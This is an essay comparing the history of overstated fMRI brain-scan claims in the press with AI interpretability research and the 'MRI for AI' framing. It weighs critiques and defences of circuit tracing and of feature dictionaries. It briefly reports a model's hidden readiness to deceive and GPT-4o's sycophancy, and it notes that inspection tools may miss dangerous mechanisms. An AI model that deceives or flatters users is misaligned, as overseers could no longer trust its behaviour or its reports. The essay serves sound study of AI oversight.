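Three days later the Times printed *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre et al., 2007), a reply from 17 cognitive neuroscientists at universities. They objected that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, so nobody can definitively tell from activity in one region whether a person is anxious. The amygdala, for example, also responds to arousal and positive emotions. They also complained that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to check the findings.

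According to *Growing Pains for fMRI* (Miller, 2008), a news article in *Science*, Russell Poldrack, who drafted the letter, called the study "closer to astrology" than to real science. Marco Iacoboni stood by the column and thought the rebuke hypocritical, because most of his critics made reverse inferences too. Poldrack agreed that they did and said the field had to deal with the problem.

Miller also noted that the two candidates who had left voters "unengaged", Obama and John McCain, were by then running against each other for president. This proves little, because primary voters had chosen them and the column had said only that they had work to do. Poldrack more usefully suggested a better study. Researchers could record the brain patterns produced by things known to make people anxious, such as snakes and hypodermic needles, and then check whether Romney's photo produced a similar pattern.

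### You love your iPhone

The Times published a very similar article four years later. In *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, Lindstrom (2011), a branding consultant, reported an experiment he had run with the company MindSign Neuromarketing to find out whether people were addicted to their phones. Eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 heard or saw a ringing iPhone in a scanner. Lindstrom found no classic signs of addiction but a "flurry of activation" in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion, and he concluded that the subjects loved their iPhones.

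In 2007 the New York Times published a claim that activity in the insula meant disgust with John Edwards. The Mind Hacks blog post *The New York Times wees itself in public* (2011) pointed out that disgust is probably the feeling the region is best known for.

Poldrack organised another letter. Forty-six people signed the full version, Poldrack (2011), *NYT Letter to the Editor*, including five who had also signed the 2007 letter. The signatories objected that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is more often linked to negative emotions than to positive ones.

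The "third" shows how weak the evidence was. Suppose, generously, that the insula were always active when people felt love. If it is also active a third of the time when they don't, activity is three times as likely with love as without it, a Bayes factor of 3. A reader who had put the chance that a ringing phone evokes love at 10% should have raised it to 25%.

The Times printed a shortened version of the letter. Yarkoni, one of the signatories, knew of no apology or explanation from the newspaper, and complained that the online column did not link to the rebuttal. The column had been the site's most emailed article for a day or two, so most of its readers probably never saw the reply. Lindstrom responded in comments on several blogs, listing his collaborators' credentials and claiming "completely reproducible results", but he did not indicate that anyone had repeated the experiment. He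 also described the discussion of his article as overwhelmingly positive.

Yarkoni was encouraged by the speed of the response. Dozens of critical blog posts appeared within 48 hours, and his own drew more than 12,000 visits. He thought the column might have gone unchallenged ten years earlier. He may be right, but the 2007 letter had not stopped the same newspaper from publishing this kind of inference again.

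### Neuro-realism and the wider backlash

Other researchers studied press coverage. In 2005 Eric Racine and colleagues published *fMRI in the Public Eye*, an analysis of 132 English-language articles from 1991 to 2004, according to the Hanns Seidel Foundation's *Neuro-Kommunikation am Beispiel der funktionellen Magnetresonanztomographie*. They coined the term **neuro-realism** for the way coverage of brain scans can make an experience seem more real or objective. *Selling brain science neurorealism* (Bownds, 2007) gives their example of a Boston Globe article about high-fat foods activating reward centres. People already knew that they enjoyed fatty food, and the scan did not make their enjoyment any more real. The column on swing voters went further by giving the scans more weight than the voters' own reports.

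Bloggers were usually the fastest critics. On the day the 2007 column appeared, Martha Farah compared the scattered spots in a brain image to tea leaves, which can support many different stories. She put more of the blame on the human habit of making up plausible stories and then believing them than on the scanner. Nyhan (2007), in *Martha Farah on fMRI interpretation*, relayed Farah's comments to readers interested in politics, and Neurocritic (2007) listed critical posts from half a dozen other sites.

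The criticism later reached a wider audience. Molly Crockett, who had signed the 2011 letter, gave a popular talk about "neuro-bunk" in 2012, and Sally Satel and Scott Lilienfeld published a critical book, *Brainwashed*, in 2013. WVAS's *Brain Scans Don't Catch The Brain In Action* (2012) said that "the backlash has begun" and cited an article by Alissa Quart in the New York Times, which had published both columns.

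### Did research practice improve?

Inside the field, reformers concentrated on how researchers collect, analyse and share data. Gorgolewski and Poldrack wrote *A Practical Guide for Improving Transparency and Reproducibility in Neuroimaging Research* (2016) partly because they feared that the field would lose credibility with the public. It gave advice on sharing data, code and publications. *Scanning the horizon* (Poldrack and colleagues, 2017) also recommended more sharing, along with larger samples, more replication, and preregistration. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before looking at the data, so that researchers can't choose an analysis because they like its result.

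Reformers also built tools to make this easier. Seaman (2019), in *Transparency and Reproducibility in the Neuroimaging of Aging*, describes the Brain Imaging Data Structure, a standard format that lets different laboratories process data with the same software, and NeuroVault, a website where researchers share their finished brain maps.

The clearest improvement is that more studies now correct for multiple comparisons. Skipping that step produced the "activity" in the dead salmon. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* examined 388 papers from 2017 and found that 4.4% reported uncorrected main results. In the five journals that Bennett's team checked for 2008, the share was between 25% and 40%.

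The survey nevertheless concluded that statistical practice had not changed since the early 2010s. This conclusion seems too pessimistic about correction in general, although one earlier survey of leading journals had already found only 6% uncorrected in 2010–2011. It is fairer about the details. Among 2017 papers that tested whole clusters of voxels, about 53% either used a looser initial threshold than experts recommended or did not report one, compared with about 61% in the earlier survey. Such loose thresholds were a large part of the problem that Eklund and colleagues had exposed in 2016. But the survey only covered papers up to July 2017, and many of them must have been well under way before that warning appeared.

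Sample sizes have also grown, though slowly. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* cites separate surveys that found medians of about 20 people in 2012–2013, 28.5 in 2015 and 33 in 2017.

The most recent evidence is discouraging. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between the brain and people's traits, symptoms or abilities. About two-thirds used MRI, and most of the others recorded electrical activity. This kind of research needs especially large samples, but the median sample was 80 people in studies that seem to have collected their own data. About 83% of these studies were too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2, and only two could reliably detect a more realistic correlation of 0.1.

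Only 26 of the 515 studies (5%) mentioned a preregistration. None used blind analysis, in which researchers make every analytical choice before seeing the relevant results, and only three tried to replicate an earlier study. Yet 96% reported at least one significant association.

That last figure suggests that researchers still have plenty of freedom to find a significant association. It doesn't mean that nearly all the findings are false, since some of the associations are presumably real. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 21 reported a significant association, but only 12 reported one that they had predicted. Preregistration was also less strict than it sounds, because in 15 of the 26 studies the researchers had collected at least some of the data before they preregistered.

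Reforms that software could make routine have spread widely, while those that required researchers to spend money or give up freedom have spread much less. It is hard to say how much the public disputes contributed to either, because journals, software developers and funders were all changing their requirements at the same time.

### Did the newspapers improve?

Better research practice does not necessarily lead to better news coverage. *Responsible Reporting* (de Jong, Kupper and colleagues, 2015) examined 306 Dutch newspaper articles about brain-imaging research from 1992 to 2012. Of these, 64% mentioned only the opportunities and 13% balanced opportunities against limitations. In five articles, neuroscientists corrected other neuroscientists' claims but did not mention the limits of their own work.

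Dutch neuroscientists had told de Jong and colleagues that they felt responsible for preventing hype. De Jong and colleagues concluded that the neuroscientists had not succeeded and were partly to blame. They cite a study of health news in which exaggeration in the press was strongly associated with exaggeration in university press releases.

The tone of coverage also depended on subject and timing. Van Atteveldt, van Aalderen-Smeets and colleagues coded 1,080 Dutch articles from 2008 to 2012 for *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type* (2014). Articles were more optimistic but no less accurate during "news waves", when neuroscience was getting unusual attention. Accuracy was low throughout, though the researchers measured it only by whether an article gave four details, such as the species tested. Articles about law were often sceptical or balanced.

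In Britain, researchers found that the number of articles about the brain rose steadily between 2000 and 2010, but according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Brain waves* (2012), their quality did not keep pace. *Resisting the Revelatory Scanner* (2012) looked more closely at how popular media discussed fMRI, and found enough critical engagement to warn against assuming that brain images simply mislead the public.

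None of these studies follows coverage past 2012, so they cannot show whether the backlash changed it. The iPhone column is evidence that one letter was not enough to stop exaggerated brain-scan claims.

### When the critics exaggerated

Some critics of brain imaging were careless with evidence themselves. Miller's article on the 2007 dispute had a sidebar headed "Don't be seduced by the brain", which presented the persuasive power of brain images as an established finding. That effect almost vanished when other researchers tried to replicate it. Vice's *The Seductive Allure of Neuroskepticism* observes that researchers and journalists had assumed the irrational power of fMRI without demonstrating it. *Cluster failure* also exaggerated when it put the number of doubtful fMRI studies at 40,000.

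Farah, who had mocked brain-scan claims as tea-leaf reading in 2007, later argued that the criticism had gone too far. Neuroskeptic discusses her argument in the post *Brain Scans: Don't Throw Out The Baby With The Dead Salmon*. One complaint she examined was that fMRI doesn't measure brain activity directly. This is true, but plenty of sound science relies on indirect measurements. A critic still has to show that a particular conclusion needs information the measurement can't provide.

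### The case against interpretability

The best-known attack on the "MRI for AI" idea came two to three weeks after Amodei's essay. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its individual neurons, features and circuits. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

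Part of their argument is theoretical. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, they argue, developers could build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against a complete explanation of a model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether a model recognised a safety test doesn't need to know how it conjugates French verbs. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a developer can't know in advance which omitted details matter.

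Hendrycks and Hiscott base the rest of their argument on history. They call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, the study of neurons in BERT, and sparse autoencoders. They also describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. The components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

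Like some critiques of fMRI, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) overstates parts of a good case. It treats saliency maps in general as having failed the test with random weights, although some methods passed. According to the newsletter version of the essay, Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole; the AI Frontiers version correctly limits this to sparse autoencoders. "Roughly nonexistent" would also be too strong now, since Anthropic has used internal methods to show that ordinary tests underestimated a model's readiness to deceive.

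They still recommend looking inside models, but through representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop that reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They suggest that the MRI analogy actually supports this method, because an MRI scan shows which areas are involved in a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. But broad patterns can be hard to interpret too. The emotion vectors in Claude are patterns of this kind, and it was hard to tell whose emotion they represented.

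### Self-criticism and replies

Some of the strongest criticism has come from the people who build the tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team announced a shift to practical problems that December and wanted a way to find out sooner when a method was not helping. It continued to study models' internals.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long list of what the field cannot yet do, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as universities and nonprofits. The laboratories' technical papers often include frank caveats too, as Anthropic's did about circuit tracing and "functional emotions". This openness compares well with the swing-voter column, which gave readers hardly any reason for doubt.

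But a caveat in a technical paper helps only people who read the paper. Fortune covered the circuit-tracing tool under a headline announcing a breakthrough in opening AI's "black box". The Dutch research suggests that companies should write their announcements as carefully as their papers.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) defends the field but concedes a good deal. He notes that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He also argues that studying networks has already improved them. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another type of network.

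On safety, however, Potts wrote that he had no success story. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI found the cause and fixed it without identifying any circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic published most of its internal examinations of models, but it still seems a sensible division of effort.

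### Who can afford to object?

All the signatories of the two letters to the Times worked at universities or medical schools, and those they criticised included a marketing company and a branding consultant. Many of the critics had a personal interest in protecting fMRI's reputation because they had built careers on it, but that interest gave them a reason to disown bad work. None of them needed permission from FKF or MindSign to speak.

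Much interpretability research takes place inside companies that sell the models under study. A company may want customers and regulators to believe that it understands its product. It also has a reason to want accurate tools, because false reassurance could lead it to release a harmful model. DeepMind's negative results show that company researchers can publish unwelcome findings, but not how many such findings remain unpublished.

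Access to data is a bigger difference. The neuroscientists could dismiss the swing-voter study without seeing its data, because the inference was bad whatever the scans showed. An outsider can do the same when a company infers too much from a feature's name. But the more careful a claim is, the more an outsider needs the model's activations to check the details it depends on.

Outside critics have interests too. Hendrycks recommended a method he had worked on, and Potts wrote his defence for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. These interests don't make their arguments wrong.

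### What could AI researchers copy?

Most of the neuroscientists' responses have an obvious equivalent. The costs here are rough judgements, as nobody seems to have measured them:

| Response in neuroimaging | Equivalent in interpretability | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick public replies | Point-by-point answers to exaggerated claims, linked from the original announcement | A few days' work; possible trouble with an employer |
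| Reporting guidelines | State how many features, layers and steering strengths the researchers tried, and how they chose the examples | A few hours per paper |
| Shared data and code | Release prompts, dictionaries and scores for every component | Low for open models; for closed ones, a risk of exposing trade secrets |
| Preregistration | Fix the hypothesis and analysis before testing on fresh prompts | A day or two of planning; less freedom to follow surprises |
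| Larger samples | Use more prompts, training seeds and models | Low for prompts; ten dictionaries cost about ten times as much as one; retraining a large commercial model is rarely affordable |
| Replication grants and awards | Pay independent teams to repeat important findings | Salaries, computing and access to the model |

Reporting guidelines are the easiest place to start. They would let readers see, for example, that a "deception" feature was the best of a million candidates. The history of fMRI suggests building such requirements into standard software, because researchers far more readily adopted corrections that their software could apply than they did preregistration.

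Preregistration may suit interpretability better than it suited brain imaging. Wacker and colleagues explain that neuroscientists struggle to plan an analysis in advance because the right choices often depend on features of the data they can't foresee. New prompts are easy to produce, so an interpretability researcher can usually explore one set freely, publish the exact analysis, and test it on another set the same afternoon. The researcher must publish before seeing the new results, because otherwise, as Wacker and colleagues warn, they could still try several analyses and report the one that works on both sets.

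## How does inspecting a neural network differ from scanning a brain?

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, for reasons that Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, lists in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). For example, researchers can test an idea on new prompts the same afternoon. Comparing interpretability to a brain scan hides these advantages. It also makes interpretability seem more reliable than it is, because the reliability of hospital scanners depends on things that networks do not yet have.

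### Where the comparison undersells interpretability

Unlike an fMRI scan, a recording of a network can cover every neuron exactly, and researchers can make one for each of millions of inputs. If researchers find that the recordings lack something, they can go back to the same neurons, which will not have changed.

A neural network's file of weights also shows which neurons connect to which, how strong each connection is, and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists are still trying to map the connections in a brain, and Olah points out that even a complete map would leave out their strength and whether they excite or inhibit. There may also be less to study in a network. Olah counts about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain, but only about 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

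Researchers can even generate the ideal stimulus for a neuron in a network. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a whole head, an ear or a patch of fur, and a neuroscientist would have to guess which pictures would show which one. With a network, software can start from random noise and adjust the picture until the neuron responds strongly. If the result is just an ear, the neuron probably detects ears.

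Inspecting a network differs from scanning a brain most in how researchers can intervene. Much of the evidence about which parts of the human brain are necessary for an ability comes from people with brain damage. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* argues that no other method that works across the whole brain is as good at showing necessity, whereas functional imaging shows only correlated activity. But brain damage isn't randomly distributed. If strokes usually damage two neighbouring regions together, and speech depends on only one of them, the other will seem necessary too. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that such patterns lead the standard analysis to mislocate functions. In a neural network, a researcher can disable two components separately or together, and then restore them. Olah cites a study in which switching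 off particular neurons in an image generator removed trees and windows from its pictures.

Finally, researchers can copy a network. Everyone who studies the standard InceptionV1 can examine the same car detector, neuron 4c:447, while neuroscientists soon lose access to any neuron they record. Researchers can also change one copy and compare it with an unchanged one, or randomise a copy to get a null model.

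Only people who have the weights get these advantages, and most researchers don't have Claude's. Having access to a network's weights also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) note in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that people often call networks black boxes even though every component is open to inspection.

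### A chip with nothing hidden

To test how much researchers can learn from complete access to a system, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, and engineers understand it at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should recover some of this organisation.

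The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes a second. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded ten seconds of each.

In one test, they jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, so one that stopped only that game may be part of an adder that the other two games did not need while starting up.

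Their other tests had similar results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type, used in different roles |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
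| Average the activity over an area, rather as fMRI does | Rhythms like those in real brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

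The six patterns look like the best result partly because of choices Jonas and Kording made. They chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and displayed particularly clear matches. They concluded that the methods had found real structure in the data but nothing close to what an electrical engineering student learns about a processor.

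The study divided neuroscientists. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some people said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, and they have no separate software. Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip does not mean that a whole field, with specialised tools and decades of work, will fail with the brain.

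Sejnowski's objections are weaker when the subject is AI. Like a brain, a trained network has backup pathways and no software apart from its connections, which makes it a fairer test of neuroscience methods than a chip. It is also easier to study than a brain because its weights normally stay fixed while researchers examine it. Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial networks because these are roughly similar to biological ones.

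The experiments on the chip were also crude, as Jonas and Kording partly admit. They could only watch three games start up, and they write that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can choose a language model's inputs to test a particular operation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and activated "California" features found using a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This result supports a specific claim about an intermediate step, which is much more informative than learning that a lesion stops a game from starting.

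Disabling one component at a time can still mislead, even in a tiny network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score. Removing only the connection from neuron 0 to itself lowered the score more than any other single lesion. Perhaps that connection restrains the neuron, and the network plays worse with the neuron unrestrained than without it.

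Fakhar and Hilgetag then disabled the components in many different combinations and calculated each one's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that component is added, taken over the different orders in which the network could be assembled. This helps in the earlier example, where components A and B can each produce the right output alone. If the score is 1 when the network works and 0 when it doesn't, disabling either component alone leaves the score at 1, so judging by single lesions, neither seems to matter. But adding A first raises the score by 1, and adding it after B raises the score by 0, so A's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, and B's is the same. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the game-playing network.

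The computation this method requires grows exponentially, because N components have 2ᴺ combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to use a sample of 1,000 orders even for their small network, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations of 30 million features. A Shapley value also measures how much a component contributes, but not what it does.

Better recordings have not solved the problem for brains either. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, observes that neuroscientists can record far more activity than they could a decade ago but still lack a theory linking it to intelligent behaviour. Jonas and Kording suggested using the chip to develop better methods. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes one attempt, in which software was trained on one part of the chip and then had to infer which transistors in another part influence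 each other.

### Where the comparison oversells interpretability

A hospital scan is useful largely because of what doctors already know. Physicists can explain how tissue produces the signal. Researchers know the arithmetic inside a neural network just as precisely, but they have no comparable theory of how that arithmetic produces concepts such as honesty. Lindsey and colleagues concede that even the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

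Human anatomy is fairly standard, so a radiologist knows where to find the hippocampus in a new patient's brain. A network has numbered layers, but researchers have no agreed map of what is in them. Two dictionaries of features trained on the same model can contain different features. The label 4c:447 is useful only to people who study one version of InceptionV1.

It isn't clear how specific a feature should be. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature that makes Haiku write the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with that word, but no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries of features tended to contain even narrower ones.

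Doctors can compare a patient with healthy people, but AI developers have no collection of healthy models to compare a new model with. If a developer finds a "threat" feature active in 3% of a new model's conversations, they have no such baseline for judging whether 3% is high. The previous model is the obvious comparison, but the developer trained a separate dictionary for it, so its "threat" feature may respond to something slightly different.

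Radiologists train by reading many scans and learning which of their readings were right. Interpretability researchers rarely get such feedback. Ameisen and colleagues did when they studied addition, because they could run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given these features based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had thought one feature stood for a sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for fuzzier subjects, such as the many varieties of refusal.

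A surgeon or pathologist can often confirm what a radiologist suspected. Researchers can confirm a fault in a neural network if they planted it themselves, but if it arose naturally, the best confirmation may be the bad behaviour that the inspection was supposed to predict.

A hospital can also use the same scanner on the next patient, but Anthropic had to train separate sets of dictionaries for Haiku and for the small 18-layer model on which it developed its method. A new type of network may need entirely new tools.

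### A map of a substitute

A feature map is less direct than the raw activations it is made from. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs those activations only approximately. When Google DeepMind's researchers compared a sparse autoencoder with a simple probe, they found that what it leaves out can matter.

Anthropic's circuit tracing examines the model even less directly. A language model has blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between its attention steps, which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a large set of features that imitates the output of these blocks. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model. Anthropic's diagrams of Claude's reasoning, called attribution graphs, trace the steps of a replacement model that the researchers have corrected for one prompt.

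The imitation is far from perfect. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million. When the replacement for the 18-layer model ran without corrections, its most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.

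To study one prompt, they add the missing part back at every step and hold the attention patterns fixed. By construction, the corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and its replacement outputs 8. The correction is +2, which brings the total to 10. A useless replacement that always output 0 would match just as well with a correction of +10. On another prompt, the MLP might output 5 and the replacement 6, and adding the old correction would give 8 instead of 5. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that the match holds "only on the given input".

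It therefore matters how much of an answer depends on the corrections. In another invented example, 70% of the influence on the answer comes from a feature and 30% from a correction. The feature, in turn, gets 80% of its input from the words of the prompt and 20% from another correction. Only 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement score. They also use a completeness score, which is more lenient because it counts partial explanations. A graph they present as representative had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

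These gaps can be largest in cases that matter most for safety. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

The graphs also did not explain attention. Asked in a multiple-choice question what year World War II ended, the model picked (B), 1945. The graph showed that it favoured the letter next to the correct answer, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's researchers described a way to include attention in July 2025, in the company's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

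Even a replacement with no error might reach its answers in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by disturbing features in the corrected replacement and making the equivalent change in the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the method also found interesting structure in an outside test, but it found hints that sparse replacements may break a mechanism down differently from the original.

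Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they say, their findings capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Researchers reported better figures in 2026, mostly for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces a free tool for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted the same next word as the original 98.7% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because the prompts came from a narrower set of tasks and Anthropic had removed the easy predictions.

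Results for images were more mixed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image-recognition model performed almost normally when transcoders replaced its late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer across the whole image. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. The pictures kept their overall composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. A replacement for a language model may lose comparable details, and nobody could spot the loss by glancing at an attribution graph.

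Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and uses a tool that would detect it 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7% (0.075/0.975).

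### Microscopes, biology, electrodes and debuggers

Researchers have several other comparisons to choose from, and each implies something different about how much they can see, how they check it and how complete the picture will be:

| Comparison | Access | Validation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital MRI | A whole organ, in limited detail | Long experience of comparing scans with surgery and autopsy | Enough to rule out some conditions |
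| Microscope | Fine detail in a small sample | Other instruments and repeated samples | A narrow view of something much larger |
| Biology | Whatever the current tools allow | Experiments by many laboratories | Knowledge that builds up over decades |
| Electrophysiology (recording neurons with electrodes) | Direct, but only for some neurons | Stimulating or silencing neurons | A sample of the activity |
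| Debugging software | Every variable, at any moment | Comparing the program with what it was meant to do | The exact cause of a fault |

Lindsey and colleagues prefer to compare their tools to a microscope, and they correctly use the comparison to point out that such tools are limited in what they can show. But a microscope forms its image from light that comes from the specimen itself, whereas an attribution graph comes from a trained imitation of the model. They also caution against taking their comparison of features with cells too literally.

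They compare the wider field to biology, as Olah and others had done in 2020. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of that article, explains that Olah's group wanted to treat interpretability as a natural science, partly because it lacked shared measures of success. This approach suits patient, exploratory work but is less helpful to a developer who has to decide next week whether to release a model. Biologists can also assume that what they learn from one mouse's liver will mostly hold for the next mouse, while nobody can yet assume that about successive versions of a chatbot.

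Inspecting a neural network is more like electrophysiology than fMRI, because electrodes record neurons directly and can also stimulate them. However, a network researcher can record everything, unlike an electrophysiologist. Electrophysiologists also often describe a neuron by what it responds to, which can be misleading. Researchers who applied this method to a chip found transistors "tuned" to brightness, although tracking brightness wasn't the transistors' function.

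A programmer using a debugger can pause a program, read any variable, change it and continue, and researchers can do the same with a neural network. But the programmer also knows what the program is for, and can look up a variable called "age" in code that somebody wrote deliberately. As Amodei explains, a network's mechanisms emerge during training and are not designed this way. Debugging is therefore the best comparison for the access researchers have to a network, but a poor one for how well they understand it. "Microscope" is probably the fairest short description of the current tools.

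### In defence of "MRI"

The microscope comparison leaves out why developers want the tools. Before releasing a model, they need to judge that particular model without relying on its good behaviour in tests, and "MRI" describes that job. The name also implies a demanding standard, because people expect a medical scan to have known error rates, to mean much the same to different specialists, and to be comparable with a later scan. If a company adopts the name as a goal, critics can judge it by that standard, whereas they could not say as confidently that a microscope had failed.

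The gaps between interpretability and hospital medicine also matter less if "MRI for AI" is a goal rather than a description of current tools. Nobody could have collected MRI scans of healthy people before MRI scanners existed. Interpretability might likewise gain reference models, agreed names for features and trained readers later, and some of these should be easier to develop than their medical equivalents because networks are easy to copy and rerun.

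Amodei mostly describes the MRI as a goal, writing of trying to create the equivalent of a highly accurate one. But when he discusses turning up a feature to change a model's behaviour, he writes that "the MRI of interpretability can help us" refine such interventions, as if the scanner already existed. He also hopes for an MRI that would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings, which no MRI does for a brain.

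These are small lapses in an essay that gives a date range for its forecast. The larger risk is that headlines may repeat the short phrase "MRI for AI" and leave out the forecast of 5 to 10 years. A developer could reduce that risk by giving a current result alongside the goal, such as the share of prompts on which its tools provide any insight.
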